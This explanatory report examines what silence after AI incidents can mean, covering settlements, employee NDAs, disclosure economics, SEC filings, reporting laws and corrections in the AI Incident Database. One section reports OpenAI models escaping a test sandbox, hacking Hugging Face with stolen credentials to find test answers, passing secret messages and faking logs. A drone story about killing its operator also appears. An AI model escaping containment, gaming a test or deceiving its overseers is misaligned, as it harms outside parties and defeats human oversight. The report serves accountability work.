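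Verdicts are not a fair sample of the claims that settled either. Cases go to trial when the two sides disagree about what a claim is worth, and those cases may be unusual. Tesla won a California jury trial in 2023 over the death of a driver called Micah Lee, and later lost one over a death in Key Largo, Florida. Lambert writes that Tesla resolves fatal cases just before they reach a jury and "lost badly" the one time it did not, which omits the California verdict. Neither verdict shows how the Huang or Mendoza trials would have ended.

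A settlement also does not stop anyone else from investigating. Story's death led the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, to open an investigation of Full Self-Driving in 2024. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage that can lead to a recall. By then it had found other crashes in which glare, dust or fog impaired the cameras and the system did not detect the problem or warn the driver in time. Bloomberg's reporters had also reconstructed the crash, partly from videos and photos they obtained through public-records requests. Both sources of information remained available after the settlement with Story's daughter. NHTSA's investigation file is a better source than the lawsuit for judging whether the software is safe.

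State authorities had not signed Character.AI's settlements with families, so they were still free to criticize the company publicly. In October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy, which its chief executive blamed on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Two days later Oregon and a bipartisan coalition of other states raised concerns about its safety and privacy practices and asked the court to protect children and consumers in any sale. A press release from the Oregon Department of Justice, *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers in Character.AI* (Nguyen, 2026), quotes the state's attorney general on the company's "failure to protect kids".

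Bankruptcy filings can also reveal what a settlement concealed. On the standard US forms, a company lists its debts, its recent payments to creditors and its lawsuits from the previous year. Character.AI had not filed its lists of assets and liabilities by mid-October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which drew on the court documents. If the company still owed money to any of the families it settled with in January, they could appear among its creditors, though a judge can allow it to withhold names or other details.

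### Agreements that silence employees

Companies also have their own staff sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts that forbid them to reveal specified information. While a settlement with a victim usually concerns one event that at least one outsider knows about, an employee's NDA may cover everything they saw at work, including incidents that never became public. The NDA also leaves no docket entry, so the only sign of an incident may be an engineer who resigns and won't say why.

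In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements that forbade them ever to criticise the company or to mention that this ban existed. Those who refused risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign and said the equity he risked losing was about 85% of his family's net worth.

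Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have been in its documents. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the ban on criticism, except where the ban applied to both sides. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, that the company's agreements had also discouraged staff from talking to the authorities.

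Before that May, outsiders could easily have misread the silence of people who had left OpenAI as a sign that there was little to criticise. Someone with most of their savings at stake would be likely to keep quiet whether or not they had criticisms, so by Bayes' rule their silence was almost no evidence. Readers cannot know to discount such silence when the clause behind it is itself secret.

Several laws now limit what such agreements can do, most of them only for certain industries or disclosures:

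- An SEC rule forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible violations of securities law to the agency.
- The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime or other violation of law.
- Federal law protects employees of car makers, parts suppliers and dealerships from retaliation if they report safety defects, which could include defects in driver-assistance software.
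- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, stops developers of the most advanced AI models from using contracts to prevent certain safety staff from reporting serious dangers to the authorities.
- The European Union's AI Act extends the bloc's whistleblower rules to violations of the Act.

The Californian law, SB 53, is the one written for companies like OpenAI, but it would not cover most of the incidents described so far. It protects staff whose job is to deal with critical safety incidents, and only when they report a violation of SB 53 or a danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An engineer who knows why a delivery robot broke a woman's hip would need to rely on another law, such as California's general protection for employees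 who report illegal conduct.

Most of these protections apply only to reports made to officials. The EU's rules also protect people who go public in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. Elsewhere, an employee may be protected when telling a regulator about an incident but may breach a contract by telling a journalist or submitting a report to the AIID. A regulator can therefore have an employee's full account of an incident that is missing from the public record.

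## What companies and regulators know but do not publish

The company that runs an AI system usually knows more about an incident than anyone else. It has the logs, the complaints and the engineers who fixed the fault, and it can often choose whether to publish any of this. Two economists argued in 1981 that people should assume the worst when a company publishes nothing, but people may instead assume that the incident was minor.

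### The argument that silence means the worst

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument about sellers who know the quality of their goods better than buyers do. It applies just as well to companies that know how serious their incidents were. The argument assumes that a company can stay silent but cannot lie, because others could check what it publishes.

Suppose four companies each had one incident last year, with severities of 0 (a false alarm), 1, 2 and 3 (a death). Customers know the four severities but not which company had which, so they judge each silent company by the average severity of all the silent companies' incidents.

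| Companies still silent | Severity customers assume | Who would look better by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 and 3 | 1.5 | 0 and 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | Nobody |

While all four companies are silent, the ones with a 0 and a 1 look worse than they are, so they publish. Customers then know that a silent company has a 2 or a 3. The company with the 2 publishes so that customers don't mistake it for the one with the 3, and customers can then tell that the last silent company has the 3. Economists call this process unravelling.

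Unlike in Young and colleagues' experiments, where a politician or a colleague ignored a direct question, this works without anyone asking the companies a question. If AI companies behaved this way, readers could treat every silence as an admission, and there would be little need for laws on reporting incidents.

### Costs, ignorance and trusting audiences

Before a company can publish, engineers have to write the account and lawyers have to review it, and the account may show attackers a weakness. Suppose that for each of the four companies, these drawbacks are as bad as looking 0.6 points more severe. The company with the 0 publishes first, which raises the average of the silent group to 2, and the company with the 1 then gains enough to publish too. But the company with the 2 would gain only 0.5 by separating itself from the company with the 3, so it stays silent. Customers can now conclude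 only that a silent company has a 2 or a 3.

If the cost rises to 1.2, only the company with the false alarm publishes. At 1.6 nobody does, and customers learn nothing from silence.

A company may also have nothing to publish because it doesn't know what happened. Ronald Dye analysed this case in 1985. Imagine eight companies, two at each severity from 0 to 3, where only one of each pair has investigated. The four that haven't investigated must stay silent, and their average severity is 1.5. The two companies that investigated and found a severity of 0 or 1 publish, because they are below that average. The six silent companies then have an average severity of 11 ÷ 6, or about 1.8. The company that knows its severity is 2 would look worse if it published, so it stays silent, and outsiders can't tell it apart from the companies that never investigated.

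If only one company in ten had failed to investigate, the company that found a severity of 2 would publish, and customers would assume a severity of about 2.5 for any company that stayed silent. Silence is therefore stronger evidence of a serious incident when the company is more likely to have found out. A carmaker whose vehicles record every crash probably knows, but a company that licenses a chatbot to schools may never hear that it gave a pupil dangerous advice. Dye's argument also implies that companies have a reason not to investigate too thoroughly.

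Finally, customers may not infer bad news from silence. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory experiment, published in 2021 as *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and chose whether to show it to a second player, who then guessed the number. The second player earned more for accurate guesses, and the first earned more when the guess was high. The first player could hide the number but could not lie about it.

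Grossman and Milgrom's logic implies that the first player should show every number above 1, and that the second should guess 1 after seeing nothing. In the experiment, players showed high numbers but often hid low ones, and those who saw nothing tended to guess too high. Hiding a 2 makes sense if the other player is likely to guess 2.5. The players who hid numbers were right on average about how others would guess.

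The guessers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback about the true numbers. People who follow AI incidents are mostly in the same position, since they rarely learn what a silent company knew.

The argument is hard to apply to real companies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models. It added that similar events could have happened at Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers without anyone revealing them. By September Meta had publicised incidents too, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

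Hugging Face had detected the break-in and announced it days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test, so OpenAI's disclosure was not entirely voluntary. A developer whose models had entered a system without the owner noticing would have been under much less pressure to speak, and might not have known about the intrusion. The developers that stayed silent in July therefore did not necessarily have worse incidents than OpenAI's, as the four-company argument implies they did.

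### Written records as evidence in lawsuits

For AI companies, one of the largest risks of recording an incident may be that the record is used against them in court. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, expected companies to become major contributors of incident data. Eight years later they have not, and he thinks liability is a large part of the reason. Someone who sues over an injury has to show that there was harm. A list of AI incidents is by definition a list of harms, and plaintiffs can obtain it through discovery. A more honest and detailed account of what went wrong is more useful to the engineers, but also to the plaintiff's lawyers.

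McGregor cites a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction, while plaintiffs in roughly two thousand other lawsuits awaited the result. He sees the verdict as a sign that courts are starting to treat software as a product that can be defective.

Companies still collect information that serves some of the same purposes, such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws. McGregor calls these "incident analogues". A company could therefore truthfully say it has no record of AI incidents while holding thousands of complaints about its AI. Someone checking an old incident may learn more from release notes and product changes than from a page headed "incidents".

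He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to liability. This could make products safer but would probably do little for outsiders. If the system worked well, they would see a change to the product without learning which injury led to it.

Others think reporting can reduce the legal risk. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes an expert from The Future Society, a non-profit, who argues that companies in court have to show they acted reasonably. A company that joined industry-wide monitoring, learned from it and made improvements has documents to prove that it did. In the same article, another analyst, Adam Thierer, worries that reports could lead to lawsuits.

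Both effects seem real, and which one is larger probably depends on what the company did next. A record helps the defence if it shows that engineers fixed a fault the day after finding it, but helps the plaintiff if it shows that they knew about a fault for a year without fixing it. A company deciding whether to write incidents down doesn't yet know which kind of record it will have. Later victims most need to see the records of faults that were known and left unfixed.

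Companies may also tell rivals about incidents and risks that they don't disclose to the public. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement between companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about vulnerabilities, threats such as unauthorised access to models, and dangerous capabilities. The institute found it unclear how the companies were carrying out the agreement.

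### What companies tell investors

Companies whose shares trade in the United States have to file public reports with the SEC that include the main risks to their business. A company that misleads investors in these reports can face legal liability, so the reports might be a good place to look for incidents that companies do not announce elsewhere.

Allmendinger and colleagues compared AI incidents with 18,229 filings by 328 companies. Of the 9,001 incidents in their merged dataset, they kept the 1,901 for which a company involved had an annual report in force before the incident and filed another periodic report afterwards. Language models sorted the incidents and the relevant passages of the filings into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, privacy or security weaknesses. The researchers compared samples of the results with a human coder's work. They then checked whether the company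 had mentioned that type of risk before the incident and whether it did afterwards.

| | Company had mentioned the risk before | Company had not mentioned it before |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned it afterwards | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Did not mention it afterwards | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

For half of the incidents, which the researchers call "missed", the company did not mention that type of risk in its filings either before or after. In November 2024, for example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, a kind of risk that Google's parent company, Alphabet, never mentioned. Alphabet had mentioned the kind of risk involved in another incident that month, when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die.

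The match is lenient, because a general warning that AI may produce harmful content counts even if the company never mentions the student. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. Another 23 incidents led a company to revise an existing warning to mention the technology, product or harm involved. The filings are therefore a very poor source of information about how an incident ended.

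The share missed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but this does not mean that companies became that much more open about their incidents, because many had added broader warnings about AI after the release of ChatGPT. Meta, for instance, added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already become real. In four of the seven cases where a company stopped mentioning a risk, it did so after a lawsuit was settled.

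Some kinds of harm are almost absent from company filings. Companies missed 98% of incidents that damaged things like public information or democratic processes, compared with 33% of those in which a system failed, made errors or came under attack. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that harms enter the filings when somebody can make the company pay for them. For example, a person whose data leaks can sue, but no particular person can sue because the public is less informed.

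The explanation fits the pattern, but the study cannot confirm it because the researchers could see only what companies disclosed, not what incidents cost them. Suppose robots injure two workers at the same large retailer. One recovers and asks for nothing, and the other receives a confidential settlement of $2 million. A reasonable investor in a company with billions in profit might not care about either injury, so the company need not mention them, and its filings would look the same after either one. They would also look the same if an injury had cost enough to matter to investors and the company had wrongly left it out.

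Company size may explain some of the gaps. Amazon had mentioned the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of its 72. A researcher would need other records, such as court files, insurance claims or records of fines, to tell an incident that cost nothing from one with a hidden cost.

Most of the incidents, 6,771 of 9,001, involved no company that files with the SEC, so this source does not cover them. OpenAI was not among the companies studied, yet the study links it to more incidents than any of them except Alphabet. Readers can draw conclusions from what these reports omit only if the company involved files them.

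### What companies must tell regulators

Several laws require companies to report AI incidents to an authority. They differ in whom they cover, how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported, and whether the public sees the reports.

| | Who must report | What | How fast | What the public sees | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful ("frontier") models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No individual reports; yearly totals without names from 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
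| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | No duty to publish individual reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | No duty to publish reports | In force since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" systems | Serious incidents | Up to 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | No duty to publish reports | First due in August 2026; postponement proposed |
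| US order on automated-vehicle crashes | Carmakers and operators named in the order | Crashes with automated driving or certain driver assistance in use | 5 days for serious crashes, monthly for some others | A table of crashes, with some details withheld | Issued in 2021, amended in 2025 |

SB 53 covers four kinds of critical safety incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three of them: death or injury caused by interference with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according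 to the National Law Review.

Developers send their reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which also accepts reports from the public. The law's reporting section, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later "may file an amended report" but doesn't have to. Even the state's file could contain only the first account, like an incident record with one news article.

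Nobody can obtain the reports through a public-records request. The office or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other agencies. CalMatters (2025), a non-profit newsroom, noted that these copies may omit whatever companies call trade secrets.

The state's first yearly report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's listing *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The listing has a column for links to reports, so the public will probably be able to read this one, but it will contain only anonymised, combined information about incidents that the office has reviewed. The office must review what developers send but can choose whether to review what the public sends, so an incident reported by a member of the public could go unreviewed and be left out of the yearly report.

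Some future reports may never reach California, because the office can accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own, even if that standard does not require companies to tell the state anything. California's totals could then fall only because companies had begun reporting to the federal government instead.

New York's law is very similar, but its deadline is 72 hours rather than California's 15 days (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The clock starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, as Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* explains, so a slow internal inquiry can still delay the report. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, which must contain the same four items as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align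 More Closely with California*. The office can also approve federal standards as an alternative, Davis Polk notes. The law does not require anyone to report until January 2027, so the lack of a New York report about a 2026 incident means nothing. Illinois has also passed a law that includes incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The EU's two articles cover different companies. Article 55 applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, who report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Under a voluntary code of practice, they should send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The AI Office could therefore have the full history of an incident that the public knows only from one early news article.

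Article 73 requires providers of AI systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing to report serious incidents to national authorities. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody is required to combine or publish these reports, and that the definition of a serious incident excludes many harms most people would consider serious. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of the rules for high-risk systems, many of them until December 2027. The absence of a report under Article 73 may therefore mean only that the duty did not apply to that type of system at the time.

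The order on vehicle crashes is the most useful of these to the public, because NHTSA publishes a table with a row for each reported crash. But companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the software version and the written description, so a reader may be able to confirm the date and city of a crash without learning what the car did.

### An incident below the threshold

The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models seemed like the sort of event SB 53 was for. OpenAI had switched off the models' safety filters to measure how well the models could hack. They found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to the outside, and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, using stolen credentials among other methods, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions.

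At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured. KQED reported that the law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

That second point is debatable. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which sounds a lot like a model deceiving its developer. The law excludes tests designed to provoke such deception, but OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking. Anyone arguing that a report was due would still have to show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and the state thought no report was due.

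Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state assembly member, told the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outsiders cannot tell, because the public does not see whether a developer has filed a report. A developer that has filed nothing may have had no incidents, had only incidents below the threshold, failed to notice one, or broken the law.

OpenAI did allow METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, to investigate. However, they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded, so the absence of criticism on those points is no evidence that OpenAI handled them well. Checking what investigators agreed to examine can help explain why an outside report omits a question.

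In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident, in which autonomous agents had hijacked a German website in May. SB 53 did not cover that incident either. Anyone who looked for public follow-up from June through August would have found no sign that OpenAI was involved.

California may widen its reporting rules, but for now the threshold that excluded the Hugging Face hack still applies. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting recommendations, announced in November, include expanding incident reporting and giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) likewise called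 on California to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents. At the start of December, Newsom was planning an order to prepare agencies for AI safety laws that had not yet passed (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*).

Federal reporting is further away. McGregor describes H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in June 2026 that would define terms such as "accident", "hazard" and "security incident" and create a path to federal reporting. He advises governments to begin with security incidents because governments already collect data on software vulnerabilities, whereas collecting data on harm means a political fight with companies that could be sued over that harm. If governments follow this advice, their records of security incidents may become much better than their records of harm to people.

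### Reports of zero incidents

Most of these laws require a report only when something has happened, so a company with no incidents and a company hiding one both send nothing. If companies had to report every month, even with nothing to report, the first would file a zero. The second would have to admit the incident, file a false zero or miss the deadline, and a missed deadline is easy to notice. Similarly, clinics in the campaign against polio report regularly even if they have seen no suspected cases, so that officials can distinguish a healthy district from a clinic that has stopped reporting.

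Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company had a serious incident last year, and a reader finds no sign of one.

| Reporting rule | Chance of finding no sign if there was an incident | Probability of an incident after finding none |
|---|---|---|
| Reports go to a regulator that keeps them secret | 100% | 20% |
| The regulator publishes reports, but companies file only after an incident | 60% | 13% |
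| The regulator publishes a report every month, including zeros | 10% | 2% |

The table assumes that a company with no incidents never shows signs of one and always files a report of zero incidents. In the first row, a reader learns nothing from silence. In the second, silence is only weak evidence that no incident occurred, because many companies may have overlooked the incident or decided that it did not qualify. The 10% in the last row is for companies that falsely report zero incidents. It is lower because someone has to sign a specific false statement, which is riskier than failing to send a form.

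Requiring companies to report even when they have found no incidents also addresses Grossman and Milgrom's problem directly, because companies can no longer stay silent. It is less effective against Dye's problem, because a company that hasn't investigated can report zero incidents in good faith. A report of zero is therefore more convincing if the company also describes how it looked for incidents and how much people used the system. Zero crashes in two million miles of driving is much stronger evidence of safety than zero crashes in 200 miles.

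SB 53's reporting section doesn't require companies to report that they had no incidents, and neither do Articles 55 and 73 of the EU AI Act. Under New York's rules, the duty to report also begins with an incident. The closest equivalent in SB 53 is a requirement that large developers regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, these summaries are due every three months unless a developer sets another reasonable schedule. But they concern harm that might happen, and because they are confidential, a missing one could alert the state but not the public.

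California's first yearly report could also show zero incidents for the whole industry. That would be weak evidence of safety because, according to Bauer-Kahan, no company's models had reached the law's thresholds when it passed, and the largest known incident of 2026 did not qualify.

NHTSA's order on vehicle crashes has come closest to requiring companies to say when they had no incidents. The original 2021 version made them file every month and confirm when they had nothing new to report. NHTSA has since amended the order, so what a company's silence means in a given month depends on which version applied then.

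None of these rules would have covered an industrial robot in an Indian factory in 2021. But the Factories Act, then in force, required a factory's manager to notify the authorities of a fatal accident, and the authorities had to begin an inquiry within a month of the notice. The state's factory inspectorate should therefore have a notice of the welder's death in Chakan and a record of an inquiry, though neither has appeared in the news.

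## Incidents with nothing more to report

If the factory inspectorate's inquiry into the death in Chakan found that a worn bracket had failed on an ordinary programmed machine, there would be nothing about AI to follow up, though the finding would matter a great deal to the welder's family and the five accused employees. Silence about an incident can be innocent because AI was not involved, as in this example, because the event never happened as described, or because the harm was small and somebody put it right. These explanations are easy to assume, but confirming one usually requires a document.

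### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London. According to the society's written summary, he described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone was supposed to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator giving final approval. When the operator withheld approval, the drone killed the operator. After its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to control it. The story went viral, and an Air Force spokesperson told reporters that there had been no such simulation, only "a hypothetical thought experiment", according to Navy Times (2023).

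On 2 June, less than two weeks after the talk, the society added a notice to its summary. According to PolitiFact, Hamilton now said he "mis-spoke" and that the thought experiment came from outside the military.

The Air Force knows better than anyone which tests it has run, but it had an obvious reason to deny this one. Atherton and McGregor warn AIID editors that such sources can be authoritative about what an institution did while protecting it from blame. Full Fact acknowledged in *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) that it could not verify which simulations the Air Force or its partners had run.

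Hamilton's retraction is better evidence than the denial, because his talk was the story's only source. An officer can be pressured to retract, and because military tests are often secret, the lack of later reports proves little by itself. But this only suggests that some test like this could have happened, and doesn't support the claim that this one did.

The society added its correction to the page where the story started, and The War Zone, a defence news site, did the same with its article. Many people saw neither page. The tweet that Full Fact examined included a screenshot of the summary, and a screenshot doesn't change when the page is corrected.

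The three main incident databases appear to have no record of the story, although a record with an unexpected title would be easy to miss. That is the right result for the AIID, whose editors normally exclude thought experiments. But a reader can't tell whether an editor rejected the story or nobody submitted it.

### The Tesla with no driver

On the evening of 17 April 2021, a Tesla Model S left a residential road in Spring, Texas, hit a tree and caught fire, killing both men inside. Associated Press' *In fatal Tesla crash, ‘no one’ was driving, investigators say* (2021) reported a local constable's statement that one man had been in the front passenger seat and the other in the back. The article added that it was unclear whether the car's driver-assistance system had been on. Investigators at the scene were "100 percent certain" that nobody had been in the driver's seat, according to a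 local television station quoted in an article in the AI Incident Database.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that the data logs recovered so far showed Autopilot had not been on. Tesla then said that adaptive cruise control, which controls speed but not steering, had been engaged and accelerated the car to 30 mph. Forbes added this to *Fatal Tesla Crash In Texas* (2021), which had already said it was possible but difficult for a driver to have crawled into another seat after the crash.

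That theory was correct. In October 2021 the NTSB (2021) announced that both front seats had been occupied when the car crashed. Its final report followed in February 2023, 22 months after the crash. Security video from the owner's home showed the two men getting into the front seats. The data recorder showed that someone had been pressing the accelerator and that the driver's seat belt was fastened, and the impact had bent the steering wheel. The driver had apparently moved to the back seat after the crash, according to CBS News' *NTSB solves mystery of deadly Tesla crash*. The constable had inferred where the men were sitting from where responders found them, which seems reasonable unless someone survives the crash long enough to move.

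The driver could not have used Autopilot on that street because the street had no lane lines. The driver could have used cruise control, but only up to 30 mph, and the car reached 67 mph. Shepardson and Jin of Reuters quoted the NTSB's finding of "no use of the Autopilot system at any time" while the driver owned the car. The NTSB's *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire* gives the probable cause as excessive speed and failure to control the car, due to alcohol and two sedating antihistamines.

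At the end of 2022, more than a year had passed since the NTSB's last announcement. The case was still open, and the agency had not yet published its conclusion about Autopilot.

The AI Incident Database still lists the crash as *Incident 337*, "Tesla Model S on ACC Crashed into Tree in Texas ..." (ACC is adaptive cruise control). The database describes the car as "reportedly traveling" on cruise control at high speed. This probably comes from Tesla's statement in April 2021, but the cruise control could not have taken the car to 67 mph on that road. All nine reports in the record date from 2021, and none covers the NTSB's findings.

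The record has changed in one respect since 2024. An automated classifier has added "Lack of capability or robustness" to the risks involved, according to the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 337*, the Japanese version as it stood in December 2026. No person has corrected the classification. The record therefore points slightly more towards the car as the cause, nearly four years after investigators blamed a drunk driver.

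### The AIID's rule for reversed reporting

For cases like this, Atherton and McGregor say editors should revise, reclassify or remove a record when later reporting undermines its premise. The guide's examples are a forged forensic report and a disputed finding that a video is a deepfake. Editors should not keep a confident claim about AI "simply because it appeared in an earlier source", and they can hold off on adding material while the facts are in doubt. They should correct errors openly and use an editor's note to explain any change to what the incident covers.

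Incident 337 probably fails the database's but-for test, because a drunk driver pressing the accelerator on a short residential street would probably have crashed even without cruise control. Removing the record would satisfy the rule, but a prominent note might help readers more, because people will keep finding the 2021 articles and wondering what happened next.

The rule works only if editors learn of the later reporting. The guide also recommends doing broad clean-ups of old records as planned projects, so an error can remain for a long time unless somebody points it out.

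A crash in another Houston suburb in June 2026 shows why the Spring finding should not be applied to similar cases. A Tesla Model 3 sped down a street in Katy and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police the self-driving software was on. In July the NTSB reported that the driver had overridden it by pressing hard on the accelerator, according to Transport Topics, a trade newspaper. OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Kills Woman in Texas Home* (2026), an AIM entry dated 20 June, describes the death as "directly linked to the vehicle operating under Autopilot".

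The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has opened its own investigation, so it is too early to conclude that the software has been cleared again. Software that a driver overrides may still have contributed, for instance by leading the driver to stop paying attention.

In March 2026 the NTSB found that overreliance on automation had contributed to two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Because the NTSB sometimes blames automation, its findings that automation played no part are more convincing.

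### The chatbots that invented a language

In 2017 researchers at Facebook and the Georgia Institute of Technology trained chatbots to negotiate over how to divide a few objects, such as two books, a hat and three balls. They gave the bots no incentive to stick to English, and the bots drifted into a shorthand. For example, "i i can i i i everything else" meant roughly "I'll have three, and you have everything else" (Fortune, 2026).

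The first coverage was calm. Inquirer's *Facebook AI chatbots made up their own language by accident* (2017), published on 20 June, described a study of negotiation. About six weeks later, other outlets reported the same experiment as a story about machines out of control. The Telegraph's headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language".

It was true that the bots had developed a shorthand and that the researchers had stopped it. But Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, had explained that they did so because they wanted bots that could talk to people. The Independent clarified that the researchers had not panicked or been afraid of the results. According to the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, Dhruv Batra, another researcher on the project, pointed out that AI agents inventing languages was a well-established field of study.

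A correction appeared within days. By 1 August, Rash (2017) had explained in *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry* that the shorthand was no surprise and that a Facebook blog post had said it might happen. Cafolla (2017) still repeated the alarming version the next day in *Facebook kills bots after they create their own language*. Eight and a half years later, a Fortune article about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, was still calling the headlines misleading.

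There was no later news because there was no victim to compensate and no accident to investigate. The AIID also appears to have no record of this story, and its rules normally exclude odd behaviour that stays inside testing. A reader can check a story like this by finding what the researchers published before the alarm. The drone story had no comparable publication, so readers had to rely on what Hamilton said afterwards.

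### A small harm that somebody repaired

The AIID does not require an incident to involve severe harm. According to Atherton and McGregor, a court filing that someone later corrected, an unjustified account suspension or brief damage to a reputation may qualify. People may have no reason to publish anything more about such incidents after the repair.

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review by the consulting firm Deloitte of a system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited publications that did not exist, and the Australian Financial Review reported the problem in August. In early October the department published a corrected version that omitted the false references and an invented quotation from a court judgment,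 and added a disclosure that Deloitte had used a generative AI model. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee.

This repair is convincing because anyone can compare the two versions of the review, and because the department that paid for the faulty work confirmed the refund, so readers don't have to rely on Deloitte's account. The department also said that the recommendations had not changed. Critics could reasonably ask how well the recommendations hold up when some of their sources did not exist, but that is a dispute about the review's quality, not a sign of undisclosed harm. If nobody publishes anything more about these errors, the most likely reason is that there is nothing more to report, though that silence would not be evidence about the firm's other reports.

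### Documents that can close a matter

A document that positively resolves a question is much stronger evidence than silence, but each kind of document answers only some questions.

| Document | What it can settle | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Final report of an investigation | What happened and the probable cause | Readers may mistake a preliminary report for the final one, or assume it covers legal liability |
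| Court ruling on the merits | Whether the claimant proved the case | A claimant can lose for lack of evidence even if the system was at fault, and an appeal may reverse the result |
| Dismissal of a lawsuit | That this lawsuit has ended, at least for now | It may follow a private settlement, a missed deadline or a filing in the wrong court |
| Regulator's closing letter | That the regulator has stopped investigating | The regulator may have lacked evidence or had other priorities |
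| Retraction or correction | That the source no longer stands by a particular claim | It may withdraw one detail and leave the rest, while copies of the original keep circulating |
| Detailed post-mortem | How the system failed and what the company changed | The company chooses what to examine and what to leave out |
| Proof of repair, such as a refund or restored account | That a particular person received a remedy | Other people with the same problem may have received nothing |

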